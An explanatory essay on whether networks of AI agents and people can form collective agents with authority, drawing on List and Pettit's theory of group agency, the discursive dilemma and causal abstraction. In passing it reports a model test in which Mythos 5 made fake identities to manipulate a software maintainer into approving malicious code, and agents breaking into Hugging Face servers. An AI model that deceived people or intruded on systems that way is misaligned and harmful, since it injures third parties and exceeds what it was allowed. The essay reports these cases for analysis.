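# Can networks of AI systems and people become collective agents with authority of their own?

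## What does it mean to call a network of AI systems and people an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps to complete a task. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent fixing a bug in a program will open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and try again, sometimes for hours. Developers increasingly run such agents in groups, and people take part as users, supervisors and colleagues. Some writers have begun to describe these AI systems and people together as a larger agent, comparable to a corporation, a state or the "Leviathan" of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

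Calling a network of AI systems and people an agent is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what "agent" means. Applied to a single system, the word can imply very little. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, calls agents goal-oriented in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It does not claim that they feel anything when they fail. Some definitions are more demanding, and Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a range of views from behavioural tests to the enactivist school, which grounds agency in the organisation of living things. Two enactivists applied their school's conditions to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also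 reject the word, but because they see large models as a technology through which people draw on what other people have learned. The behavioural sense is enough to describe what a single system does, but whether it is enough for a group is disputed.

### How agents and people are linked

The simplest link between agents is a message, which one agent writes and another reads before its next step. Agents can also leave material in a common store, such as a folder or a message board, where others can pick it up later, including agents that started work after the agent that left it had stopped. An agent can also delegate by breaking a task into parts, starting further agents (sub-agents) with their own instructions and tools, and collecting the results.

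*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a typical design. Three components stay the same from job to job: an "Orchestrator" that deals with the user, an "Architect" that keeps a library of reusable agent definitions, and a "Monitor" that checks for problems such as a sudden surge in the number of data rows or a cost overrun. For each job, the system creates specialised agents to do the work, and all the parts communicate through a shared record of the job's state. The Monitor can let an agent continue, warn it, pause it, abort it or make it retry. It makes these decisions using ordinary software that applies preset thresholds, without consulting a language model.

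Agents can also affect one another without communicating directly. Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo*, a Vietnamese news account, describes SwarmWorld, a simulation in which MIT researchers placed 200 agents with no manager. One agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it on its own device. Biologists call coordination through traces left in the environment *stigmergy*; ants do it with trails. The researchers assigned no jobs, but some agents came to roam and test while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them.

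Connecting AI systems and people in a network does not by itself make the network an agent. *Superminds Test* (2026) studied MoltBook, a large online society of AI agents, and found that most posts received no response and that the agents often failed at trivial coordination. As a group, they did no better on complex reasoning than the best individual models.

People have several roles in such networks. A user sets the task, a supervisor watches the work and can stop it, and a colleague works alongside the AI agents. As examples of colleagues, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) gives managers who route work through AI agents and people who brainstorm with them. The paper places mixed networks on a range between all-human and all-AI groups. A mixed network, in this sense, is a set of people and AI systems that exchange information and affect one another's actions, whether or not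 the set is an agent.

A person can also be a target. Fourie recounts a test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. The model researched the people who maintain a piece of software, created fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. A single model did this, but the maintainer would be in the same position if a thousand agents had targeted him. He affects what happens and bears the consequences, but he never agreed to take part.

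### Organised behaviour, agency and authority

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) collected the words that journalists used within days: "swarm", "hive mind", "hierarchical quasi-government". These are different claims, and each needs its own evidence. To call the agents a "swarm" is to claim that their behaviour was organised. "Hive mind" adds the claim that the group itself had a mind, or was at least an agent, and "quasi-government" adds the claim that the group had authority over its members.

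People walking in opposite directions through a busy underpass sort themselves into lanes, which nobody planned and which let everyone move faster. The crowd's behaviour is organised, but only the individual walkers are trying to get somewhere. If someone closes an exit, each walker looks for another way to their own destination. *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and the language model Claude, contrasts crowds with corporations in terms of prediction. A random crowd is probably easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds, while it is often useful to model a corporation as something with goals and beliefs.

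The committee of a village film club hears a report on the accounts, votes to buy a new projector and applies to the council for a grant. When the council refuses, it tries a charity. The committee has a picture of its situation, an aim, and a way of acting on both, which is roughly what the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require of a group agent. How much of an agent a committee is may depend on how it votes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) compares voting mechanisms by the degree of collective agency they produce. But although the film club's committee is an agent, it has no authority, because the council owes it nothing and members who dislike the projector plan can stay at home.

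A court, unlike the committee, has *de facto* authority, which is the power to have one's directives treated as reasons to act, whether or not anyone ought to treat them so. When a court orders a man to pay damages, he may pay even though he thinks the judges got it wrong, because he treats the order itself as a reason to pay. His bank will act on the order too. *Legitimate* authority is authority that those subject to it have good reason to accept. A warlord's tribunal may have *de facto* authority without any legitimate authority.

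Of the three claims, the one about authority does not depend on the one about agency, as a queue shows. A newcomer goes to the back because that is how queues work, and he would feel the others' disapproval if he didn't. The queue is a convention, a regular way of acting that each member follows because the others do. It constrains how people act without being an agent of any kind. Grinbaum compares the OpenAI agents' order to queues and markets for this reason. He holds that the order gained authority in the empirical sense, but he does not claim that it met all the conditions of corporate agency. So a record of agents deferring to "the collective" would not establish that a collective agent existed.

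### Meta-agents, swarms and Leviathans

"Meta-agent" has two meanings that are easily confused. The older comes from the study of complex adaptive systems. *Towards A Novel Unified Framework* (2017) traces it to the theorist John Holland, who used the term for complex agents that form out of the behaviour of smaller, simpler ones. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) applies it to organisations, corporations and families.

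Programmers also use "meta-agent" for a program that designs or directs other programs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) studies systems that propose and refine new agents, and *PeroMAS* (2026), a system for discovering materials, has a "Meta Agent" that plans the work of four others. A meta-agent in this sense is one more member with a supervisory job, whereas Holland's consists of its members. The presence of a supervisor does not show whether the network as a whole is an agent. The term "collective agent" avoids this confusion because it means a group that itself represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them.

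AI safety researchers often say "super-agent" for the same thing. The prefix refers to the agent's composition, not its strength. Jørgensen and colleagues use the word for the danger that simple AI systems might inadvertently form something with capabilities and goals that no individual system has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses this as "emergent agency" and distinguishes the emergence of dangerous capabilities from that of dangerous goals. This distinction matters because a group could acquire the first without the second. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term "Group Agents", with fully automated corporations as its example, and says such agents could arise by design or through markets in AI services.

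The word "swarm" has changed its meaning. In the textbook sense, set out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a swarm consists of many simple agents that together produce large-scale patterns beyond the reasoning of any of them. In robot swarms, for example, engineers give each robot simple rules and get flexible collective behaviour from local interactions (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, *Just aware enough*, 2026). Today's "swarms" of language-model agents, by contrast, have very capable members. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, defines one as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which a flock of starlings need not have. Software vendors use the word for teams of coding agents. A typical example is TechRadar's *Agentic swarms will change how everyone uses AI*, by the head of one such firm. Critics find the word frightening or anthropomorphic. The newsletter Understanding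 AI agrees that it is uncomfortable but defends it, arguing that the OpenAI agents were mostly clones working together.

People use the term "hive mind" even more loosely. The AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger told CBS News that a bee colony may be better viewed as having a single mind, which is a strong claim about agency. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* covers teams of agents playing computer games. In it, researchers say that one company's agents acted more like a hive, while the rival team had a single leader and made decisions democratically. "Hive" here seems to describe little more than a style of coordination.

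In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes used the name for the state, which he saw as an artificial person made up of the people it represents. The sociologists Callon and Latour took up the name in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (1981), which studies how social actors build their own scale rather than assuming in advance that some are large and others small. The political theorist David Runciman connects the idea to AI in *The Handover* (2023), which, according to InkWell Management's summary, describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people have already lived with for 300 years. His comparison is more cautious than that summary suggests, since Kirkus Reviews quotes him as calling them "both like and unlike AIs".

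Engineers have taken up a narrower part of Hobbes. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, borrows his point that agreements mean little without enforcement, and proposes enforcing them with smart contracts, programs that execute an agreement automatically. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Leviathan stands for AI, which tempts mathematicians by offering certainty without the work of understanding. That paper does not discuss networks. Calling an AI network a Leviathan may be a claim about authority, a comparison with companies, or just a complaint.

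### Why the question became practical

In June 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the AIs of the day to cavemen because they worked in isolation. Understanding AI, drawing on Brown's interviews, reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In the July 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

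Larger groups of agents mostly save time, and their benefits are easy to overstate. Brown would not give the multi-agent method even a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result, and he did not know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, of between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 would mean that agents never get in each other's way. The usual formula is that *N* workers speed up a task by a factor of *N* to the power λ, so 100 agents would work between 10 and 25 times as fast as one. Each agent would add much less than it could achieve alone, but the speedup is still a strong reason to run 100 of them. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley have also found benchmarks on which teams outscored single agents that had plenty of time, though on only a few examples.

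Rules and tests have not kept up with these networks. Grinbaum observes that existing frameworks for governing AI mostly address the design of individual systems and treat the moral relation as one between a human and a machine. Meertens and colleagues find little guidance on when to evaluate individual units and when to evaluate the collective. They point out that treating every collection of components as one agent may hide differences that matter, but also that examining a single drone reveals little about what a swarm can do. Similarly, a developer who tests one AI agent and finds it harmless still knows little about what a thousand copies sharing a message board would do.

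### Truth, usefulness and harm

One can judge the description "this network is an agent" on three separate grounds, and they can give different verdicts.

Scholars disagree about whether groups can literally be agents. According to Fourie, List thinks firms, courts and states are, because the best theories in social science represent them as goal-directed and could not otherwise explain what they do. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez disagrees, arguing that only individual people have intentions in the proper sense and that groups have only "as if" intentions. If he is right about firms, he is presumably right about networks of AI agents as well.

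Calling a network of AI systems and people an agent may be a useful way to predict its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues set aside whether a group is literally an agent, and ascribe agency to it when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They note that people already say "country A wants X" and find it a helpful approximation. But not every goal ascribed to a group helps predict its behaviour. If a goal ranks every outcome equally, any behaviour counts as pursuing it, so ascribing that goal produces no false predictions but no useful ones either.

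Calling a network an agent may also do harm. Grinbaum worries that the phrase "rogue AI collective", which one news site used for the OpenAI agents, invites readers to blame the collective and to scrutinize less the people who designed, deployed and supervised the system. A description can have this effect even if it is true and useful. A security team might get its best predictions by treating 700 agents as one attacker, but a court that adopted the same shorthand could overlook the company that ran them.

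## What must a group have to count as an agent?

The film club's committee meets the conditions for agency in List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), which applies the same conditions to groups, people and machines. An agent has representations of how things are and motivations about how things should be. It can also act on the two together to change its surroundings when they are not as it wants them.

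Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives a simple example of an agent, a robot whose only goal is to stand bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table. When its sensors register a bottle on its side, it moves, grips and lifts in whatever way suits the bottle's size, shape and distance. In bad light it may misjudge where the bottle is or knock a glass off the table, but in normal conditions it succeeds reliably enough. Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, even though it always turns to face the sun, because it adjusts only to the sun's angle. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal through larger changes in its circumstances by changing what it does, an ability he calls purposive flexibility.

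None of this requires consciousness, and Pettit leaves open what form the representations take. So a group can qualify if its organisation lets it take in information and act on it, as the robot's sensors and wheels do.

### Why a crowd fails

Interviewed in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), List says that a crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties without being a group agent. The walkers in the underpass, for instance, have no arrangement for combining what each of them notices into a view held by the crowd, or for deciding what the crowd should do about it.

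People can even share a goal and act on it together without forming a group agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can save the child alone, so they form a human chain. He asks what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and seen the child on a crumbling cliff. Nothing about the group determines the answer, so one can only guess what such helpful people would have come up with. A church or a company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new circumstances.

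A group can also be very good at something without being an agent. List describes a 1990s study in which Nicholas Miller, at the University of Maryland, marked a class's multiple-choice exams along with that of an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. The imaginary student did much better on average than the real ones. But its answers were only a tally, and nobody checked whether they were consistent with each other. That hardly matters in an exam, but an agent has to act on its views, and if they contradict each other it may not be able to act at all.

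### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a company has three people review each invoice. It pays if and only if the supplier is genuine (P) and the amount is right (Q). The reviewers judge one invoice as follows.

| | Supplier genuine (P)? | Amount right (Q)? | Pay (P and Q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

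Each reviewer is consistent. But if the company takes the majority view on every question, it holds that the supplier is genuine (P) and the amount is right (Q), and also that it should not pay. Different majorities support P and Q, and only Reviewer 1 belongs to both.

Legal scholars noticed the problem first. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take from Kornhauser and Sager the case of three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The defendant can win if the judges vote directly on liability, but lose if they vote separately on the two premises. In a more extreme example, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so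 every claim has a two-to-one majority, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, the earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. Any group that stands by its past decisions can be limited in the same way.

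Majority voting has no such trouble with a single question. List and Pettit's companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: Two impossibility results compared*, cites May's 1952 proof that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a short list of attractive conditions when a group has to choose between just two alternatives. The dilemma appears when the answer to one question bears on the answer to another.

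### The impossibility theorem

The dilemma is not limited to majority voting. List and Pettit proved that if a group has at least two members and faces questions connected as P, Q and "P and Q" are, no rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments can meet all of the following conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of views that the members might hold, so long as each member's own views are rational.
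- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which members hold which views, so nobody's judgment has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the rule treats all claims alike.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's views are complete, consistent and deductively closed. For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation, and never both. It also accepts whatever follows logically from its other views.

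The invoice shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that claims with the same number of votes must get the same verdict. Three claims have two votes each: P, Q, and "P and Q are not both true". So the rule must accept all three or reject all three, and either way the group contradicts itself. If it accepts them, the group believes P and believes Q but denies that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness forces the group to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has also rejected.

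Adding reviewers does not help. With five, two might accept both P and Q, one only P, one only Q, and one neither. P, Q, and the negation of "P and Q" would each get three votes, so the group would still contradict itself. Requiring unanimity does not help either, because the three original reviewers would not collectively accept "P and Q" or its negation, and the company would have no view about whether to pay.

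List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" but concede that systematicity is demanding. A company might reasonably want its answer to "should we pay?" to depend on its answers to the other two questions, which systematicity forbids. But Pettit reports that later results raise similar problems for roughly any procedure that settles each question from the members' views on that question.

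### How a group comes to hold a view that its members reject

Real groups do manage to hold consistent views, so they must be giving up one of the conditions. They can give up universal domain by talking until their members' views line up. This means the members can be arranged in a single row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then produces the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent because that person is. The three reviewers cannot be arranged this way, because Reviewer 1 would have to stand in the middle for P and Q but at one end for payment.

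A group can instead give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or give up completeness by leaving some questions open. The method that matters most for group agency, the *premise-based procedure*, gives up systematicity. The reviewers vote only on whether the supplier is genuine and whether the amount is right, and the company draws the conclusion from the results. It therefore pays, although two of its three reviewers think it should not. Under the same procedure, the employees in List and Pettit's example would give up their pay rise although all of them oppose doing so.

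Pettit also describes a more flexible method, the *straw vote*. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If the results conflict, they discuss which one to give up. The reviewers might decide to pay after all, or that the supplier is not genuine or the amount is wrong. Any of these would make the company's views consistent, but each would give it at least one view that a majority of reviewers had voted against. If none of the reviewers will give way, Pettit says, they have failed as a group and may have to dissolve.

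List and Pettit conclude that a rational group cannot mirror its members question by question and has to develop what they call "a mind of its own". The theorem rules out learning what a group thinks by polling its members on each question. It does not prove that any group has developed a mind of its own, and a spreadsheet could apply the premise-based procedure without being an agent.

### Agency without a group mind above the members

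List and Pettit hold that a group agent's attitudes and actions *supervene* on the contributions of its members, so "a mind of its own" does not mean something extra that exists independently of them. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels, because the picture cannot change unless at least one pixel changes.

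In the same way, the company can change its view on the invoice only if its procedure or something the reviewers contribute changes. But the votes on P and Q settle whether the company pays, so the reviewers' opinions about payment are not needed to determine its decision. Those opinions are not enough to determine it either. Suppose Reviewer 3 had accepted the supplier and rejected the amount, as Reviewer 2 did. One reviewer would still favour payment and two would still oppose it, but the majority would now reject Q, and the company would not pay.

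A supplier who wanted to know whether the company would pay could therefore go wrong by asking each reviewer, "Would you pay this?" The supplier would do better to learn what the company accepts about the supplier and the amount, and how it reasons from there. List and Pettit generalise this point in their case for real group agency. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List holds that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups, although group agency has "individualistic" foundations. He and Pettit reject both the view that groups are nothing at all and the view that they involve some mysterious further force, such as Rousseau's general will.

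### Telling group agents from pretenders

In 1979, the philosopher Peter French made organisation central to corporate agency. As Fourie summarises it, French argued that a corporation has an *internal decision structure*, consisting of an organisation chart and rules for reaching corporate decisions. The chart shows who answers to whom, and under the rules, particular people's acts count as the corporation's decisions. When a clerk presses a button, for example, the same event can also be described as the company paying its supplier. For French, the corporation is itself an agent, and what it does is more than the sum of its members' acts.

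Pettit says that French's structure broadly corresponds to what he and List call a group's organisational structure. But the discursive dilemma shows that a structure is not enough. A company could have a clear organisational chart and decide every question by majority vote, and still end up with views that nobody could act on.

Some groups look like agents because people speak for them. A commentator may say that motorists want cheaper fuel, and a company's finance director may say that the company intends to pay by Friday. Pettit distinguishes the two groups by how each would act if circumstances changed and whether anyone can make commitments on its behalf. Motorists have no procedure for deciding what to do if fuel prices fall, and they owe nothing to anyone who relied on the commentator. The company has procedures for adjusting its plans that survive changes of staff, and others can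 hold it to what the finance director said.

When the finance director, as an authorised spokesperson, states what the company intends, the statement itself makes this the company's intention, because the members have agreed to act on what the spokesperson says. The company cannot later claim that the spokesperson misread its mind, whereas someone who reports what motorists want may have misread the evidence. The company can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind, by pledging not to do so. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit treats the capacity for contract and commitment as common to all the group agents we recognise.

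Commitment is a good sign of group agency, but its absence is weaker evidence against it. Pettit allows that, strictly speaking, a group agent could form without commitment. Researchers who cannot ask a group for a promise can use tests based on its behavior instead.

### Objections from individualists

A fictionalist accepts that "the company wants to expand" is useful to say but denies that it is literally true. On this view, the company is a front for the people who run it. Velasquez bases his "as if" view of groups on the claim that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in a conscious mind. People may ascribe them to a group because it behaves a little like a person, or because someone has declared, often through law, that it should be treated like one.

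Some groups fit this description. Hobbes thought that a group could form by letting one person speak for everyone, and Pettit grants that one might see the result as a single powerful individual to whom the others lend their efforts. But when the employees give up their pay rise under the premise-based procedure, none of them holds the view on which the company acts, so the company could not be a front for anyone. The bottle-righting robot has no consciousness, yet it is an agent in List and Pettit's sense. Velasquez can refuse to call the robot an agent too, but then he is using a stricter sense of "agent" than they are, so the dispute is no longer particularly about groups.

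The philosopher H. D. Lewis objected on moral grounds to treating groups as agents. Writing shortly after the Second World War, when people were arguing over whether the Germans were collectively guilty, he held that only individuals act and answer for their acts, and that saying otherwise fails to respect the dignity of the individual. On his view, talk of a group's acts is at most shorthand for a sum of individual ones. This is convincing about a whole people, which has no procedure for making decisions. But Fourie cites Held for a distinction that Lewis's argument leaves out, which is that one can hold a collective responsible if it has a decision procedure, but not a random collection of people. One can also blame a company without excusing its directors.

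Kirk Ludwig's objection in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) concerns the meaning of sentences such as "we lifted the piano", which seem to describe something done by a single large agent. On his analysis, the sentence means that the piano went up and that each of us, and nobody else, did something to bring this about. It refers only to individual agents. He extends this approach to institutions, arguing that a company signs a contract when someone signs in a role that others have accepted.

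Pettit can agree with Ludwig about the piano, since he denies that even the rescuers on the beach form a group agent. The company is a harder case, because Ludwig's analysis explains who signed the contract and why the signature counts, but we may also want to know why the company wanted the contract. If the company wanted it because of other things it had already accepted, even though most of the board was opposed, then a list of what each director wanted will not explain why. Ludwig could reply that the full explanation still involves only directors and the rules they follow. List and Pettit accept that too, so they and Ludwig still disagree only about whether the company's aims also help explain what it does.

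Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that science has no need for group agents. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. About two million years ago, a change in their environment forced early humans to hunt together or starve, and they learned to pursue a common goal with a partner, each in a known role. Chimpanzees seem not to do this when they hunt monkeys, as each tries to catch the prey for itself. About 150,000 years ago, human groups became too large for everyone to know each other, and people began to coordinate through conventions shared across their culture. Tomasello speaks of a "we" at both stages, but Spiegel reads this as shorthand for individuals who synchronise their intentions.

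List and Pettit could accept all of this history as an explanation of how people became able to form committees and companies. Their argument for group agency begins with something the history does not explain, which is what a particular committee will do when its members' votes conflict.

Spiegel also objects to List and Pettit's argument that treating a group as one agent often gives a simpler explanation of what it does. She replies that a convenient explanation doesn't prove that the agent exists. Her comparison is with the laws of heat, which are simpler than the laws of moving particles but can be derived from them. This comparison may help her opponents more than it helps her. Physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles do not conclude that a gas has no temperature. Similarly, even a complete explanation of a company's decisions in terms of its staff would not by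 itself show that the company has no aims.

Her criticism of how List and Pettit use the impossibility theorem is stronger. When majority voting yields a contradiction, she says, the natural conclusion is that the members have failed to form a group view. They can loosen the conditions and accept the result, and there is no need to posit a "group mind". She notes that *Group Agency* itself calls the arguments for a group's autonomy "epistemological", meaning that they concern how hard it is to work out a group's attitudes from those of its members. She points out that this difficulty does not bring a new entity into existence.

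The two sides disagree less than they seem to. List and Pettit also propose that groups loosen the conditions, and Pettit agrees that members must go along with the result and that a group which cannot resolve its contradictions has failed. Spiegel and List both judge what exists largely by what our best theories describe, but they disagree about whether those theories must include group agents. Spiegel thinks that social science can in principle do without them, and that AI-assisted research will make this easier. She has not shown this for any particular firm, but she fairly objects that List and Pettit give no example of group behaviour that they can explain better without mentioning the members. The theorem shows what a group agent would have to be like, but whether we need the idea remains open until one side produces such a case.

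### What members must do, and whether AI systems could do it

On Pettit's account, members must also acquiesce, which means doing what the group requires of them and accepting that others will do the same. They must do so intentionally, but only in a weak sense. A climber who knows that a mountain is dangerous and goes up anyway risks his health intentionally, even though he would rather not risk it. Likewise, a worker can meet this condition while caring only about her wages, as long as she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does. Someone who had no real choice, such as a person who takes a job because the alternative is starvation, can still be a member of a group agent.

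*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about how a group agent can begin. On Pettit's theory, a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something seems to be the act of an agent, and the group is not one yet. Pettit's emphasis on acquiescence suggests an answer, because each person can agree to follow a procedure before the group agent exists. This works well for a club with a founding meeting, but it is less clear how it would work for a network that nobody set out to found.

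The three basic conditions do not exclude AI systems. List thinks that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all support agency, and he calls groups such as the Roman Catholic Church arguably the first artificial agents. Pettit, however, defines group agency as something that human beings exercise together. He argues that people do not usually serve a group by reflex, because they see their actions as something others can hold them responsible for. It is doubtful that this is true of AI agents. An AI agent can write that its work will help the group and then do the work, which resembles a human worker's foresight. But a sub-agent that receives one part of a task, with no information about the whole, lacks even this semblance of foresight.

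A network of such sub-agents might still be a collective agent. Pettit describes ant colonies and beehives as agents whose members are agents too, although the insects act more or less mechanically, like the cells of a body. So a network of AI systems could qualify as a company does, through members that knowingly follow a common procedure, or as a colony does, through members that know nothing about it. If AI systems cannot acquiesce, their network could not qualify as a company does, but it could still qualify as a colony does.

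How a network reaches decisions may matter more than what its members are made of. In many systems, one AI agent sets the goals, keeps track of the overall work and hands out tasks. That agent is close to Hobbes's single spokesperson, and such a system may be better described as one agent with many helpers. A better candidate for a collective agent would be a network whose agents keep a shared record of what they have accepted, check new proposals against it and can together overrule any one of them. The record would also have to outlast the agents that wrote it, as a company's policies outlast its staff.

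If identical copies of one model judge alike on every question, majority voting among them will never produce a contradiction, but the group's views will be those of any single copy. Such a group could still be an agent, though an observer would have less reason to look beyond the individual copies unless the copies had seen different evidence or held different roles.

People in a mixed network can be members in Pettit's full sense. An engineer who reviews the agents' proposals, knowing what the network will do with her approval, meets the condition even if she dislikes the job. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick into approving malicious code would not have been a member even if the trick had worked. His approval would have been essential to the plan, but he would not have foreseen what he was contributing to.

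## How can a collective agent be detected from its behaviour?

List and Pettit's conditions concern what a group represents and wants, but someone watching a network of AI agents may see only what it does. That observer can still take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from how the system's makers meant it to work (the design stance). A woman playing chess against a computer could in principle work out its next move from the currents in its circuits or from its code, but in practice she does better to assume that it wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen.

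In *Hierarchical Agency*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit uses the intentional stance to decide whether a group is an agent, by asking whether it makes sense to model the group as one. For example, it may be easier to predict an ant colony's behaviour from goals such as surviving, growing and protecting the queen than from the interactions of individual ants. This makes collective agency partly testable, since two people who disagree about the colony can check whose predictions come true. But the answer also depends a lot on the observer, because someone who could track every ant would have less need to consider the colony's goals.

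### Agents made of agents

Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for cases where it is useful to treat both a group and its members as agents. The two levels can have different beliefs and conflicting goals. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal because this would serve its other aims, while the employees may not want this at all. A group may also gain agency at its members' expense. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of conflict between a group and part of one member. An agent may support the group's goal of getting more done, while one part of that agent, the desire for sleep, conflicts with it. So an observer cannot infer the goals at one level just from the goals at another.

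Kulveit thinks the field lacks the mathematics to detect collective agents from their behaviour. He wants a theory in which a group and its members are the same kind of object, so that the same analysis works at every level. Game theory usually treats players and coalitions as different kinds of object.

A review of *Hierarchical Agency* gives a toy model in which the members have intentions and the group does not. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A player who expects the other to anticipate any definite choice has a good reason to toss, so if both toss, each is acting sensibly given some goal and some belief. But no goal could make two tosses the best choice for the pair, because the value of tossing is the average value of the four possible results, which cannot be higher than the value of the best one.

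Splitting an agent into smaller ones is much easier. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures* represents agents by their beliefs and combines them by a weighted form of multiplication. It proves that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents. So being able to describe a system as a hundred agents does not show that it has a hundred parts that matter. To justify describing a hundred agents as one, we need a test that some groups would fail.

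### When a rule responds to a goal

Jørgensen and colleagues turn the intentional stance into such a test. They begin by defining a single agent, using causal models that separate a decision from the rule that produces it. A thermostat's decision is whether to switch the heating on or off, and its rule is to switch it on below 18 degrees. Suppose an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room. A person who wanted to be warm would soon stop switching it on in the cold, but the thermostat would carry on as before because its rule does not depend on what the heater does.

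Under the definition, something is an agent relative to a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a standard of rationality. The main standard, *best response*, requires the agent to always follow a rule with the highest expected utility, given how everything else in the model works. It must do so even in situations that an experimenter creates by intervening, so having behaved sensibly so far is not enough.

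By this definition even the thermostat is an agent, relative to a goal that ranks every outcome equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it responds differently to the same inputs in at least two situations. This can be stricter than Pettit's account. His bottle-righting robot can handle bottles of many shapes, but if its program is fixed, it always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so it does not count as non-trivial.

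### One agent in place of many

The next step is to find out when a single agent is an accurate model of a group. Jørgensen and colleagues use a *causal abstraction*, a simpler model of a system that still correctly predicts the effects of changing the system.

Suppose an analyst wants to replace a detailed model of a firm's 50 buyers with a model of one buyer, "the firm". She first decides which parts of the detailed model correspond to each part of the simple one. She then needs to translate outcomes, so that the 50 buyers' orders become the firm's total order, and interventions, so that a bonus for 30 of the buyers becomes some change in what the firm wants.

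She can now predict the effect of the bonus in two ways. She can work out how the 50 buyers would respond and add up their orders, or she can translate the bonus into a change in the firm's wants and work out what the firm would order. If the two predictions agree for every intervention she can translate, and when she does nothing, the simple model is a valid abstraction. In symbols, let *y* be an intervention, τ the translation of outcomes and ω the translation of interventions. The outcomes of *y*, translated by τ, must have the same probabilities as the outcomes of ω(*y*) in the simple model. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. If the firm is a non-trivial agent in a valid simple model, the analyst can treat the buyers as a collective agent.

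Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the *actor-critic* learner, a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which changes the world and may lead to a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor aims only for a high prediction from the critic, and the critic aims only to predict accurately, so neither aims for the reward itself.

Suppose the actor can take two actions, and the world can end up in a good state, where the chance of a reward is 0.8, or a bad state, where it is 0.1. The first action leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for the first action and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If an experimenter swaps the two states' chances of reward, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17,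 and the actor switches to the first action. An agent that wanted the reward would have chosen the same action as the actor in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that these choices match for all values of these probabilities.

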